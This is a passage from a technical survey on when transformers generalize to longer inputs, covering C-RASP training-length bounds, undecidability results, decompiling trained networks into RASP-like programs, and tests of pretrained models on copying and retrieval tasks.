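Only one automaton with at most two states fits the examples. It keeps its state on an a and switches on a b, so it accepts strings with an even number of b's, which is the parity task. A learner that searches automata therefore gets parity right at every length after seeing strings of at most two letters. No C-RASP program computes parity, so a learner that searches C-RASP programs never gets it right at every length.

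For automata with c states, Chen and colleagues prove that strings of length 2c − 2 are enough. Reaching any given state takes at most c − 1 letters, testing a transition from it takes one more, and distinguishing the resulting state from any other takes at most c − 2 more.

Some languages allow no such formula. Chen and colleagues show that an algorithm can compute an upper bound on N(c) if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two programs compute the same function. Given a bound, we could run both programs on every input up to that length, since programs that agree on all of those inputs agree everywhere. Conversely, if we could decide equivalence, we could compute a bound by going through all pairs of programs up to complexity c, skipping the equivalent pairs and finding the shortest input on which each remaining pair disagrees. No algorithm can decide equivalence for context-free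 grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages. For these grammars, N(c) is finite for every c, but no computable function bounds it.

For C-RASP, the answer depends on which operations a program may use:

| Programs | Example | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, numbers up to T | More 1s than 0s | O(T^2) |
| Two layers, K heads, numbers up to T, no added constants | 1s are ahead at most positions | O(T^O(K)) |
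| Counting only up to fixed thresholds | Exactly n a's | Exponential in program size |
| All of C-RASP | Any equation in whole numbers | No computable bound |

### One and two layers

The one-layer programs count the 1s in a string of bits and make one comparison. If the string has n bits and k of them are 1s, the program accepts when

a·k − b·n − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. Majority has a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0. Chen and colleagues call T the precision of the program.

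The slides for Chen and colleagues' talk sketch the proof for the case where d is 0. A program then accepts if the fraction of 1s is greater than b/a. Take a second program with a different threshold, b'/a'. The gap between the thresholds is

|a'b − ab'| / (aa') ≥ 1/T^2,

because the numerator is a whole number other than 0 and neither a nor a' exceeds T. In a string of T^2 bits, each additional 1 raises the fraction by 1/T^2. Some number of 1s therefore brings the fraction above the lower threshold but not above the higher one, and the two programs disagree. With the constant d included, the bound is still O(T^2).

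In the two-layer class, each of K heads tests at every position whether the fraction of 1s so far exceeds that head's threshold. The second layer counts the positions where each head's test passes, multiplies each count by a whole number, adds the results and compares the total with a multiple of n. For example, a program with one head might accept a string if the 1s so far outnumber the 0s at more than half of the positions. On 1100, the 1s outnumber the 0s at the first three positions, so the program accepts. On 0011 they never do, so it rejects, although both strings contain the same bits.

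To bound the shortest disagreement, Chen and colleagues treat a string as a path on a graph that moves one step right for every bit and also one step up for every 1. Each head's threshold is a straight line from the origin, and the head answers yes while the path is above its line. The output depends only on the share of the path that lies above each line. The proof then has three steps:

1. Replace strings with continuous paths. The combinations of shares that such paths can produce form a finite number of regions with flat sides.
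2. Find the part of a region where one program accepts and the other rejects. The equations for its sides contain only moderately large whole numbers, so it can't be arbitrarily thin, and some point inside it is a minimum distance from every side.
3. Approximate the path for this point with a string of bits. The error shrinks as the string gets longer, and at a length of T^O(K) it is too small to cross a side.

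Chen and colleagues have no matching lower bound, but their best guess is that some programs need a length of about T^K, at least while K is small compared with T. If so, each additional head would multiply the required length by T.

Even these bounds are large compared with the length of the program, because T is the size of the numbers, not how many digits they have. With ten binary digits, T can be as large as 1,023, which makes T^2 about a million. Each additional digit doubles T and quadruples T^2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of digits in the program.

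The two-layer class also leaves out much of C-RASP. Its heads can't add a constant, so they can't check whether the a's are ahead of the b's by at most 4. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), Yang and colleagues prove that the class can't recognize brackets nested up to a fixed depth. The paths of such strings stay in a narrow band along one line, while each head's line either moves ever further from the band or stays inside it. Past a certain length, the heads can't distinguish strings of the permitted depth from strings one level deeper. Chen and colleagues left added constants and a third layer as open problems.

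### Why full C-RASP has no computable bound

Yang and colleagues settled both problems by proving that no computable bound exists for C-RASP, even with two layers. Their proof turns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers, into programs. Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

Any Diophantine equation can be split into small steps of the form x = c, x + y = z or x·y = z. Yang and colleagues represent each number by how often a symbol occurs in a string. C-RASP can check the first two kinds of step directly, by comparing a count with a constant or a sum of two counts with a third. It can't multiply two counts, so they lay out a multiplication as repeated blocks. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 is

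```
xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY
```

The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters are for bookkeeping. At every y, the program checks that the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that there are as many z's as Z's. The Z's cancel the z's in each finished block, so every block must contain as many z's as there are x's. There is one block for each y, so the total number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. Further checks keep the symbols in the right order.

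The full program expects one such segment for each step, with a separator between segments, and checks that each variable has the same value wherever it appears. It accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution.

In their slides, Yang and colleagues use the equation x^4 + y^4 + z^4 = w^4. It has the solution

95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4,

which is the smallest in positive whole numbers. Suppose the program also requires all four numbers to be positive, to rule out trivial solutions such as 0, 0, 1, 1. It needs only eight multiplications, two additions and a few steps that copy a number. But an accepted string must write out the intermediate results as well, and w^4 alone takes about 3 × 10^22 symbols. On every shorter string, the program gives the same answer as a program that always rejects. That program is simpler, so the minimum-complexity interpolator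 would return it.

Other equations require even longer examples, and the required length grows faster than any computable function of program size. Suppose an algorithm could compute a sufficient training length from the size of a program. We could then decide whether an equation has a solution by building its program, computing the length and running the program on every string up to that length. If the program rejected them all, it would be equivalent to the program that always rejects, and the equation would have no solution. Such a decision procedure would contradict Matiyasevich's theorem.

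The result also applies to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, because these transformers recognize the same languages as C-RASP. It is consistent with Huang and colleagues' guarantee, since every individual task still has a finite threshold. But even a learner given the maximum size of the true program can't determine when its examples are long enough.

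### A short program that needs long examples

Yang and colleagues do find a computable bound for the positive fragment of C-RASP. Its programs can add counts and compare the total with a constant, but they can't subtract counts or compare one count with another. For example, they can check whether a string contains at least five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's. The fragment matches transformers that also round their attention weights. These transformers can attend to only a limited number of positions at once, because weights below the smallest positive number they can represent become zero.

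For these programs, strings of a length exponential in the program's size are sufficient, and in the worst case they are necessary. The program

```
#a = n
```

shows why they can be necessary. If the alphabet contains only the letter a, the program accepts exactly one string, which consists of n a's. For n = 1,000,000, the constant takes 20 binary digits. On all strings of up to 999,999 letters, the program agrees with one that always rejects. Each additional digit in the constant roughly doubles the length at which the first disagreement occurs.

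To show that exponential length is always enough, Yang and colleagues rewrite each count as a chain of statements about earlier positions. "At least three a's" becomes "there is an a, an earlier a, and another a before that". The chain has one link for each unit of the constant (here, three), so the rewritten program can be exponentially longer than the original. An older theorem about this kind of logic says that a formula that accepts at least one string accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the formula. Yang and colleagues apply the theorem to a program that accepts exactly the strings on which two given programs disagree, which bounds the length of the shortest such string.

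Short training examples may therefore not be enough, even when the program is short. The million-a's program fits on one line, but training on strings of 100,000 letters provides no evidence for it. The program that always rejects is shorter and fits the same data. The example therefore fails the diversity condition in Zhou and colleagues' conjecture and does not contradict the conjecture, but it shows that the condition concerns the length of the examples as well as their variety.

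The equation programs and the million-a's program are extreme cases, unlike most of the tasks in the experiments. The programs for majority and balanced brackets, for example, contain no large constants. It is unclear how many of the observed failures happened because the training inputs were too short. Yang and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause, citing a 2021 study of addition by Nogueira, Jiang and Lin. In that study, models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters that trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit numbers, but training on 30-digit numbers could enable models to add 60-digit numbers. Beyond a certain point, more examples made little difference.

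### Bounds based on a network's weights

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, measure complexity by the properties of a network instead of the size of a program. They use Huang and colleagues' Limit Transformers and ask when two of them that nearly agree on all short inputs must nearly agree on all inputs. For one layer and finite precision, the inputs must reach a length of

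N = O( max { 2^(p/γ), L^2 Δ^7 |Σ|^6 τ^2 / ε^2 } ).

Here p is the number of bits of precision, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position vectors, |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet, τ is how far back the position-based attention scores reach, and ε is the permitted error. The margin γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores that a position can give.

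The term 2^(p/γ) comes from rounding. Limit Transformers multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length N, so a position whose score is γ below the highest gets N^(−γ) times as much weight. Once N reaches 2^(p/γ), this factor is at most 2^(−p) and rounds to zero. Attention then becomes a plain average over the positions with the highest score. With p = 16 bits, this is certain to happen at a length of 65,536 if γ is 1, or about 4.3 billion if γ is 0.5. Izzo and colleagues note that attention may behave this way at much shorter lengths in practice.

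The rest of the proof replaces a long input with a short one. A head that averages over a million positions, 30 per cent of which hold an a, gives the same average on a ten-symbol string with three a's. Izzo and colleagues construct a short string that nearly preserves these proportions for both networks at once. The networks nearly agree on the short string, so they must also nearly agree on the long one.

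For two layers, Izzo and colleagues assume exact arithmetic and build the short string by sampling stretches of neighbouring symbols from the long one, which preserves the overall proportions and the local patterns. The resulting bound on training length can grow exponentially with the weights in the first layer. In one of their examples, the network finds every earlier occurrence of the last k symbols and outputs how often each symbol came next. A heuristic calculation suggests that a training length of (1/ε)^Θ(k^2) is enough for this task, and this length grows quickly with k.

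Yang and colleagues explain why a two-layer bound can exist here even though C-RASP has none. Izzo and colleagues limit how sharply a feed-forward step's output can change, but every known translation of C-RASP into transformers needs a step whose output can jump. To check whether two counts are equal in a string of n symbols, a network that stores counts as proportions must distinguish proportions that differ by only 1/n. If its output can change only gradually, the outputs for equal and nearly equal counts become more similar as n grows. The computable bound therefore covers approximate answers to smooth tasks, not the exact comparisons in the equation programs.

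Izzo and colleagues' experiments follow the same pattern. They trained one-layer networks on two tasks, one of which was averaging the bits at every pth position. For a given training length, the error levelled off as test inputs grew longer. This plateau was lower when the training inputs were longer and higher when p was larger. Two-layer networks on the lookup task behaved similarly, with larger errors for longer patterns and larger alphabets.

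### Longer examples or more of them?

Chen and colleagues' learner is given every input up to length N. Even with only two symbols, there are more than 10^15 strings of length up to 50, so real training uses a small sample. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn calculate how the length of the examples trades off against their number. They study transformers of any depth that round all their numbers and have no position encodings. Their main learner draws random weights until the network fits the training data, which favours functions that many settings of the weights can compute.

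One of their tasks is to detect whether a string contains every letter of an alphabet. If the alphabet has 15 letters, no string shorter than 15 can contain them all, so a network that always answers "no" is right on every shorter string, however many there are. Only about 3 in a million random strings of 15 letters contain the whole alphabet, compared with about 78 per cent of random strings of 60 letters. Making the examples four times as long therefore makes those on which this network is wrong about 260,000 times as common.

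Henry and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. Below a certain length, which depends on the task and the size of the networks, their theorem gives no guarantee for any number of examples. Just above that length, a modest increase can exponentially reduce the number of examples required. Once most examples are long enough to be informative, making them longer helps little, and adding more examples helps more. The constants in these bounds are too large for the bounds to predict actual training lengths.

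Henry and colleagues tested the predictions with ordinary gradient descent. They kept only runs that fit the training data perfectly, and tested on strings five times as long as those in training. For the same total number of training symbols, fewer but longer strings often gave much better results. Tasks that need larger networks also required more and longer examples, but the size of the network being trained had relatively little effect. Task complexity therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network being trained, as a preference for simple solutions would predict. However, they measured complexity by the size of a network and its alphabet, not by the length of a program.

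## Do trained transformers contain short programs?

A network can generalize to longer inputs, as a short program would, yet compute its answers in some other way. Weiss and colleagues compared attention patterns with programs and found few matches, and decompilers for Tracr models work on compiled weights, not trained ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues converted the weights of ordinarily trained transformers into programs. They could usually reduce a network to a program of a few lines if it generalized to longer inputs, but rarely if it didn't.

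### An exact translation

Their target language is D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. It keeps select, aggregate and elementwise operations but gives them the graded scores of real attention. Every program starts from `token` and `pos`, which represent the current symbol and position as vectors with a single 1. If q_i is the query at position i and k_j the key at position j, `select` computes the score

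q_iᵀ A k_j,

where the matrix A is part of the program. `aggregate` applies softmax to the scores and averages the values, as an attention head does. A further operation, `project`, converts a variable into scores for the possible next symbols. If numbers are rounded, `pos` is left out and the matrix entries are suitably restricted, D-RASP expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

The translation works because the running vector at each position is a sum. In the first layer it is a token part plus a position part, so an attention score is a product of two sums. Multiplying it out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` line. A network with one layer and one head takes 13 lines: these four, two aggregations, one elementwise operation for the feed-forward step, five projections and a final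 softmax.

Layer normalization divides each running vector by the vector's own standard deviation, so the size of each part depends on all the others and the parts can no longer be treated separately. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a fixed number, which makes the step linear. They prove that if a network behaves the same after this change, its D-RASP translation gives exactly the same outputs.

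An exact program can be very long, because every route information can take through the network gets its own variable. A layer with four heads keeps each variable and adds four copies, one per head, and splitting up the feed-forward step then doubles the total. The number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. One such network has about 3 million weights, but its translation into a program has 16,201,616 lines.

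### Pruning and naming

The next step removes whatever the network doesn't need. Each connection between parts of the network gets a gate. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. Gradient descent then adjusts the gates to minimize

(difference from the original network's output) + λ · (expected number of open connections).

A larger λ gives a shorter program that follows the network less closely. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the researchers first prune connections between whole heads and layers, then expand only the surviving connections into separate routes and prune again. They train the fixed numbers for layer normalization at the same time.

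In the last step, they try to replace each remaining matrix or function with a named primitive from a small library. For example, `k == q` selects positions whose key equals the query, and `k == q-1`, applied to positions, selects the preceding position. They managed this for 34 per cent of the selections in their published programs, 30 per cent of the projections and 19 per cent of the feed-forward operations. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs.

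Huang, Bakalova and colleagues compare a program with the network by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which both give the same answer at every scored position. They count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy reaches 90 per cent, and they pick the shortest program that reaches it. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols, but they measure match accuracy on inputs of up to 150.

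### The program for copying

Copying a string without repeated symbols gave the cleanest result. The network had two layers with one head each. With clearer variable names and the rules for markers left out, its program is:

```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, k == q-1)
previous   = aggregate(s1, token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=previous, k == q)
follower   = aggregate(s2, token)
logits1    = project(follower, out == in)
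logits2    = project(constant)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the string is 1, 3, 4, 2, and a marker written here as COPY asks for the copy:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | START | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | COPY | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| `previous` | – | START | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | COPY | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| `follower` | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | COPY |
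| `prediction` | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | END |

The first line makes every position select the one before it, and the second stores the symbol found there. The third line selects a position whose `previous` equals the current symbol, which is the position just after that symbol's earlier occurrence. The fourth line fetches the symbol at that position, and the fifth gives it a high score as the next output. The sixth line adds a constant bias towards END, and the last line converts the total scores into probabilities.

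The program has two extra rules for markers. At COPY, the third line looks for the position after START, which holds the first symbol of the string. After the final 2, `follower` contains only COPY. The fifth line ignores markers, so only the constant is left and the program outputs END.

Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head. Zhou and colleagues' one-line RASP-L program for the task uses the same lookup, so here the network does run the program they had in mind.

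### Other programs, expected and unexpected

The method extracted a three-line program for finding the most frequent letter. The program averages all the symbols seen so far, uses each letter's frequency as its score, and applies softmax. The method reduced two networks to this same program: a one-layer network whose full translation has 56 lines, and the four-layer network, whose full translation has more than 16 million.

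The conjecture correctly predicted success at counting from Zhou and colleagues' RASP-L program, but the trained network works differently. The RASP-L program finds the start marker and reads the end number from its place in the prompt. In Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' program for the network, one matrix maps every number to the next, so that 12 gives 13. Attention compares the current number with any larger ones in the context, and the program stops when there are none. This works because the end number is always the largest in the prompt. The program also fits Zhou and colleagues' observation that counting networks add one to almost any number they are given and make their mistakes in stopping.

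One result goes against the idea that training settles on the simplest program. A transformer was trained to copy strings in which symbols may repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols may not. After 3,300 training steps, it matched pairs using attention alone. Later in the same run, it had switched to a feed-forward step that combines three neighbouring symbols into one variable, which has to distinguish 4,096 combinations when there are 16 symbols. Both programs have nine lines, but Huang, Bakalova and colleagues describe the earlier one as simpler, and the later one did not perform better.

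Line count is a poor measure of a program's description length in bits, because lines can hold very different amounts of information. The sorting program has only five lines, but the first contains a matrix with an entry for each pair of about 150 numbers, more than 22,000 entries in all. The matrix favours numbers slightly larger than the current one. A person can state that pattern in a sentence, but no primitive in the library captures it.

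### Which networks could be decompiled?

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues used 11 algorithmic tasks and the same 17 formal languages as Huang, Yang and colleagues. They counted a network as length-generalizing if it was right on at least 90 per cent of inputs with 101 to 150 symbols.

| | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
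| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers trained networks with all 108 combinations of their settings, and these figures describe only the network that generalized best on each task. The table therefore shows that networks selected this way often contain a short program, but not how often an arbitrary trained network does.

Comparing networks on the same task is more informative, because the task can't explain the difference. Three networks that copied sequences in reverse order were perfect at the training lengths. Two of them generalized to longer sequences and could be decompiled, although one had two layers and the other four. The third got nothing right at 101 to 150 symbols and couldn't be decompiled. Of the 31 networks and saved checkpoints for the algorithmic tasks, 13 had both properties, 18 had neither, and none had only one. But ten of those 18 were checkpoints saved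 partway through just two training runs.

Some entries in the table are weak evidence. Three of the nine decompiled languages need no attention. For strings of alternating 1s and 0s, for instance, the program determines the allowed next symbols from the current one. Two of the three algorithmic failures involve networks that had not learned their task even on short inputs, so we would not expect to find a correct short program in either. At the training lengths, the addition network was right on 50 per cent of inputs and the parity network on 93.9 per cent.

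### What a failed decompilation means

For five languages, the method extracted no program even though the networks generalized, giving correct answers on every test input up to length 150. The networks' behavior changed when the researchers made layer normalization linear. One of the five languages consists of brackets nested at most three deep. The method succeeded at depths 2, 4 and 12, where the programs compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and nothing suggests that depth 3 needs a longer program. Three more of the five have C-RASP programs, according to Huang, Yang and colleagues. So short programs exist for these four languages. Either the networks compute something else, or they contain the program in a form that the method can't extract.

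The fifth language is flip-flop, which has no C-RASP program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues say the failure to decompile it is consistent with the theory. That failure is weak support because the method failed in the same way on four languages that do have programs. The researchers also suggest that their flip-flop network did so well only because they had not designed especially hard test strings.

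Layer normalization is probably not the only obstacle. When the researchers left it unchanged and only pruned connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90 per cent. This result is better evidence that their computation is complicated, although a different way of dividing the networks might reveal a simpler structure.

The match criterion is also harder to meet for networks that don't generalize. About two thirds of the inputs are longer than any in training, and on those the program has to reproduce the network's mistakes. To check whether this explained the failures, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4 per cent accurate at the training lengths but did badly on longer inputs, and tried to decompile them using only inputs of up to 50 symbols. This worked for three. The other three remained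 complicated even on inputs they handled almost perfectly, which is the best evidence in the paper that a network can learn a task without a short program. The programs for the first three can't explain why those networks fail on longer inputs, because the programs no longer match the networks there.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues interpret the method's failures on non-generalizing networks as a finding about transformers, not a defect in the method. This interpretation would be safer if the method reliably found programs in networks that do generalize. For now, a successful decompilation is strong evidence about one network, but a failure could have several explanations.

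### How much the program varies

For each of the eight algorithmic tasks that generalized, the researchers also fixed one architecture and trained it from ten random starting points:

| Task | Decompiled | Generalized | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority, two symbols | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
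| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeats | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse, no repeats | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The link between short programs and length generalization is weaker here than in the main results. At least three of the 80 networks yielded a program but didn't generalize, and at least three others generalized even though they yielded no program. A short program can be wrong on long inputs, so the first group doesn't contradict the conjecture, but it shows that a network that is easy to decompile may still fail to generalize.

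The programs for finding the most frequent letter were identical in all ten networks, but the seven decompiled copying networks gave three different programs. So training doesn't always arrive at the same program, even with the same architecture and task. Some of the differences may be small, since the method counts any change in the lines as a new program.

The extracted program also depends on how strongly the network is pruned. For 10 of 21 networks, every pruning run that reached 90 per cent gave the published program. For 17, every such run kept either a subset or a superset of the published program's connections. Different runs therefore mostly recover the same core computation but keep different amounts of detail. Sun and Toneva also cite a more general difficulty. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that one algorithm can fit several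 circuits.

A program can also meet the 90 per cent threshold while omitting part of what the network does. The sorting program gives the right answer on 90 per cent of inputs, but its network was right on practically all inputs longer than 50 symbols. Two of the published programs fall below the threshold in their final form, because naming the primitives lowered match accuracy from 92 to 80 per cent for a program for interleaved majorities, and from 94 to 86 per cent for a second counting program.

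### Networks built to be readable

Another approach is to restrict the network so that every setting of its weights corresponds to a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this by giving each variable its own directions, as in Tracr. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned table pairs every query value with one key value, and the head copies from the nearest position that matches. Other heads count matches, and feed-forward steps act as lookup tables. Each choice starts as a mixture of the options, which training gradually sharpens until one option remains. The trained network converts directly into Python code.

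This guarantees a readable program, but not a general one. Friedman and colleagues trained one network that also uses an induction head. Its code for finding the previous symbol lists a separate case for each position: position 2 reads position 1, position 3 reads position 2, and so on. Such a list doesn't cover positions beyond its end. The D-RASP program for copying states the same rule once, as `k == q-1`. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their networks struggle with longer inputs and with finding concise solutions, and that training fails to find some programs that a person could write.

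In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such networks on nine tasks and checked the extracted code. Earlier studies had scored each output symbol separately, which can make a poor program look good. The best addition network got 75 per cent of symbols right but only 2.7 per cent of complete answers. For listing symbols from most to least frequent, the figures were 83 and 16 per cent.

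A program can score perfectly on complete answers and still contain an error. One histogram program was right on every sampled test but answered 6 for an input of seven 4s. Its code counted to seven correctly, but 7 was missing from its list of possible outputs because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues then ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. They found 42 errors, all on inputs where some value appeared six or seven times. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks made no errors on any of these inputs. Checking every input was possible only because the inputs were so short.

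A program can be hard to understand as a whole even when its individual parts are readable. On one input to the frequency-ranking program, one line correctly counts four 4s. The final step multiplies this count by learned weights and adds it to many other scores, and this contribution changes the answer from right to wrong. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes like this one but could not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

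Later designs in the same direction include *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) and the Discrete Transformer, introduced in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Lee and colleagues tried changes to training based partly on *Adaptive Transformer Programs* and got mixed results that varied between random starting points.

The restrictions also limit what we can learn from these networks about ordinary ones, because the restrictions rule out any solution that isn't already a program. Lee and colleagues' addition experiments suggest that this limit can matter. Partway through training, while its choices were still mixtures, one network gave the complete correct answer 90.5 per cent of the time, but the program extracted from the same weights got all the answer's digits right only 14.2 per cent of the time.

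## Does the account hold for pretrained language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks trained from scratch on a single task. A pretrained language model instead learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, and users then give it tasks through prompts.

Pretraining could leave a model with circuits that new tasks can reuse. *Extrapolation by Association* reports, at small scale, that the ability to handle longer inputs carries over from one task to a related one. Pretraining also gives a model uneven practice at different tasks, because ordinary text repeats names and phrases in their original order much more often than in reverse. But pretraining can't change which functions one fixed set of weights can compute at every input length, because that depends on the architecture.

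### Ten retrieval and copying tasks

Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, tested pretrained models on ten tasks. They first worked out which tasks have a program in positional C-RASP, the counting language whose programs guarantee length generalization under idealized training.

| Task | Input | Answer in each direction | C-RASP program |
|---|---|---|---|
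| Neighbour of a symbol that occurs once | k 3 m p, query m | Right: p; left: 3 | Yes |
| Neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence | k 7 m p 7 r, query 7 | Right: m; left: k | Yes |
| Neighbour of a symbol's last occurrence | k 7 m p 7 r, query 7 | Right: r; left: p | No |
| Copying without repeats | k 3 m | Forward: k 3 m; backward: m 3 k | Yes |
| Copying with repeats | 7 7 k | Forward: 7 7 k; backward: k 7 7 | No |

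Each row covers two tasks that differ only in direction, and Jobanputra and colleagues prove that direction never affects whether a program exists. When every symbol is unique, for example, the program records, for each pair of symbols, whether the second directly followed the first. On "k 3 m p" it records k3, 3m and mp. For the query m, it gets the right neighbour from the pair that starts with m (mp) and the left neighbour from the pair that ends with m (3m), so the same records work in both directions. Finding the last occurrence is a version of the flip-flop task, which has no C-RASP program.

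### Prompted models

The open models tested were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion. Each prompt contained up to five worked examples, followed by a string of 10 to 50 symbols. The instruction-tuned versions tended to write code for these tasks, so Jobanputra and colleagues told them not to.

Every model did better to the right than to the left, and better forward than backward, at every length and with every prompt. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" were not the cause. It also appeared in a practical task, where the Llama models listed the changes in a software project's history almost perfectly in the order given, but less accurately in reverse.

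Whether a task has a C-RASP program did not predict how hard it would be at these lengths. The models were almost perfect at forward copying of strings with repeats, which has no program, but did badly at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, which has one. Neither result contradicts the theory, which concerns inputs longer than any in training. Fifty symbols is short compared with the documents these models learned from, and a few examples in a prompt are not the training the theorem assumes.

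On longer text, the models made the kind of mistake we would expect if they copy by matching. Jobanputra and colleagues asked them to copy shuffled mock Latin of about 500 tokens, then examined the errors in copies of roughly the right length. Almost every error began just after a token that had more than one successor in the paragraph. For example, one copy reached "magnam", which should have ended the sentence, and continued with "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier. Chance explains part of this pattern, because a token with several successors must occur several times and so fills more of the text. But if errors occurred at random, some would also have followed tokens with only one successor, which made up more than half of the distinct tokens in a typical paragraph. With the same prompts, even the smaller models copied 500-token passages from new research papers without a mistake.

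### What fine-tuning changed

To test whether errors came from too little training on the tasks or from a limit of the architecture, Jobanputra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task. They trained it on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 symbols. Training error reached zero on all ten tasks. On the longer inputs, accuracy remained perfect on the six tasks that have programs and fell on the four that don't. The difference between left and right largely disappeared.

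The attention heads help explain this. Induction heads retrieve the symbol after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and anti-induction heads retrieve the symbol before it. Pretraining had made the induction heads stronger than the anti-induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. In the fine-tuned models, disabling the induction heads reduced forward copying accuracy to zero and left backward copying intact, while disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect.

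So pretraining explains the directional gap, and the division between tasks with and without programs remained after pretraining. The second finding comes from one fairly small model, though. Jobanputra and colleagues also note that nobody knows which lengths count as "longer than training" for a large model, and that the limit might rarely matter if the model's training texts are long enough.

### Inserting a RASP program

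If pretraining leaves a useful circuit weak or missing, researchers could try to install one. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, compiled three RASP programs with Tracr and trained GPT-2 large to imitate the compiled networks' internal states. Their objective was

task error + change on ordinary text + average over layers of (1 − cos(W h_i, c_i)),

where h_i is GPT-2's running vector after layer i, c_i is the compiled network's, and W is a learned matrix that translates the first into the space of the second. The middle term discourages the model from forgetting what it learned in pretraining. They also trained the model to ignore whatever lay outside the translated part of its running vectors.

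The programs checked whether several types of bracket each balance, counted the x's in a string of x's and y's, and added two numbers. On inputs like those in training, the model reached 99.9, 99.2 and 95.0 per cent accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on all three, so the interesting comparison is on unfamiliar inputs:

| Test | With inserted program | Ordinary fine-tuning | Can the compiled program do it? |
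|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, last one missing | 96.6 | 75.3 | Yes |
| Brackets, up to three times the length | 98.5 | 88.6 | No |
| Brackets, a new type added | 99.1 | 84.3 | No |
| Counting, only x's | 21.9 | 33.3 | Yes |
| Counting, every y replaced by z | 4.6 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Counting, up to three times the length | 2.8 | 3.5 | No |
| Addition, carry through every digit | 47.8 | 49.1 | Yes |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9 | 6.6 | No |

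The model seems to have learned something other than the compiled programs. A model that ran them would be right on all four rows marked "Yes", but this one failed on three, and it succeeded on two bracket tests that the compiled program can't handle. The inserted variables do affect the model's answers, since adding noise to them on the bracket task hurt accuracy more than adding noise elsewhere.

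Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that RASP-L might explain why only the bracket task improved. This fits RASP-L's rules, because checking brackets only requires comparing counts, while the counting task requires turning a count into a written number, which RASP-L doesn't allow. The explanation is tentative because the evidence comes from three tasks and one random seed.

### The position-encoding gap

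The C-RASP theorem covers GPT-2's learned absolute position vectors but not the rotary encodings used in many current models. The later extensions by Sarrof and colleagues and by Kraus and colleagues do not cover rotary encodings either.

Jobanputra and colleagues trained small rotary networks from scratch on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. The retrieval results matched C-RASP. On copying strings without repeated symbols, networks with absolute encodings extended perfectly to longer strings, but rotary networks trained directly on the task did not. Copying did work when the researchers took a rotary network trained to find the right neighbour and applied it once for each symbol of the copy. Suitable weights for a rotary network therefore exist, but training on the copying task itself did not produce them. The existence of a program is thus a less reliable sign that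 training will succeed with rotary encodings than with absolute ones.

For copying with repeats, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that no one-layer rotary transformer can copy every string of up to five bits. Two layers are enough for strings of length up to O(ρ²/log ρ), where ρ bounds the overall size of the weights. This construction needs larger weights for longer strings, so it doesn't give a single network that works for all lengths, which is consistent with C-RASP.

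### Copying by models of 2026

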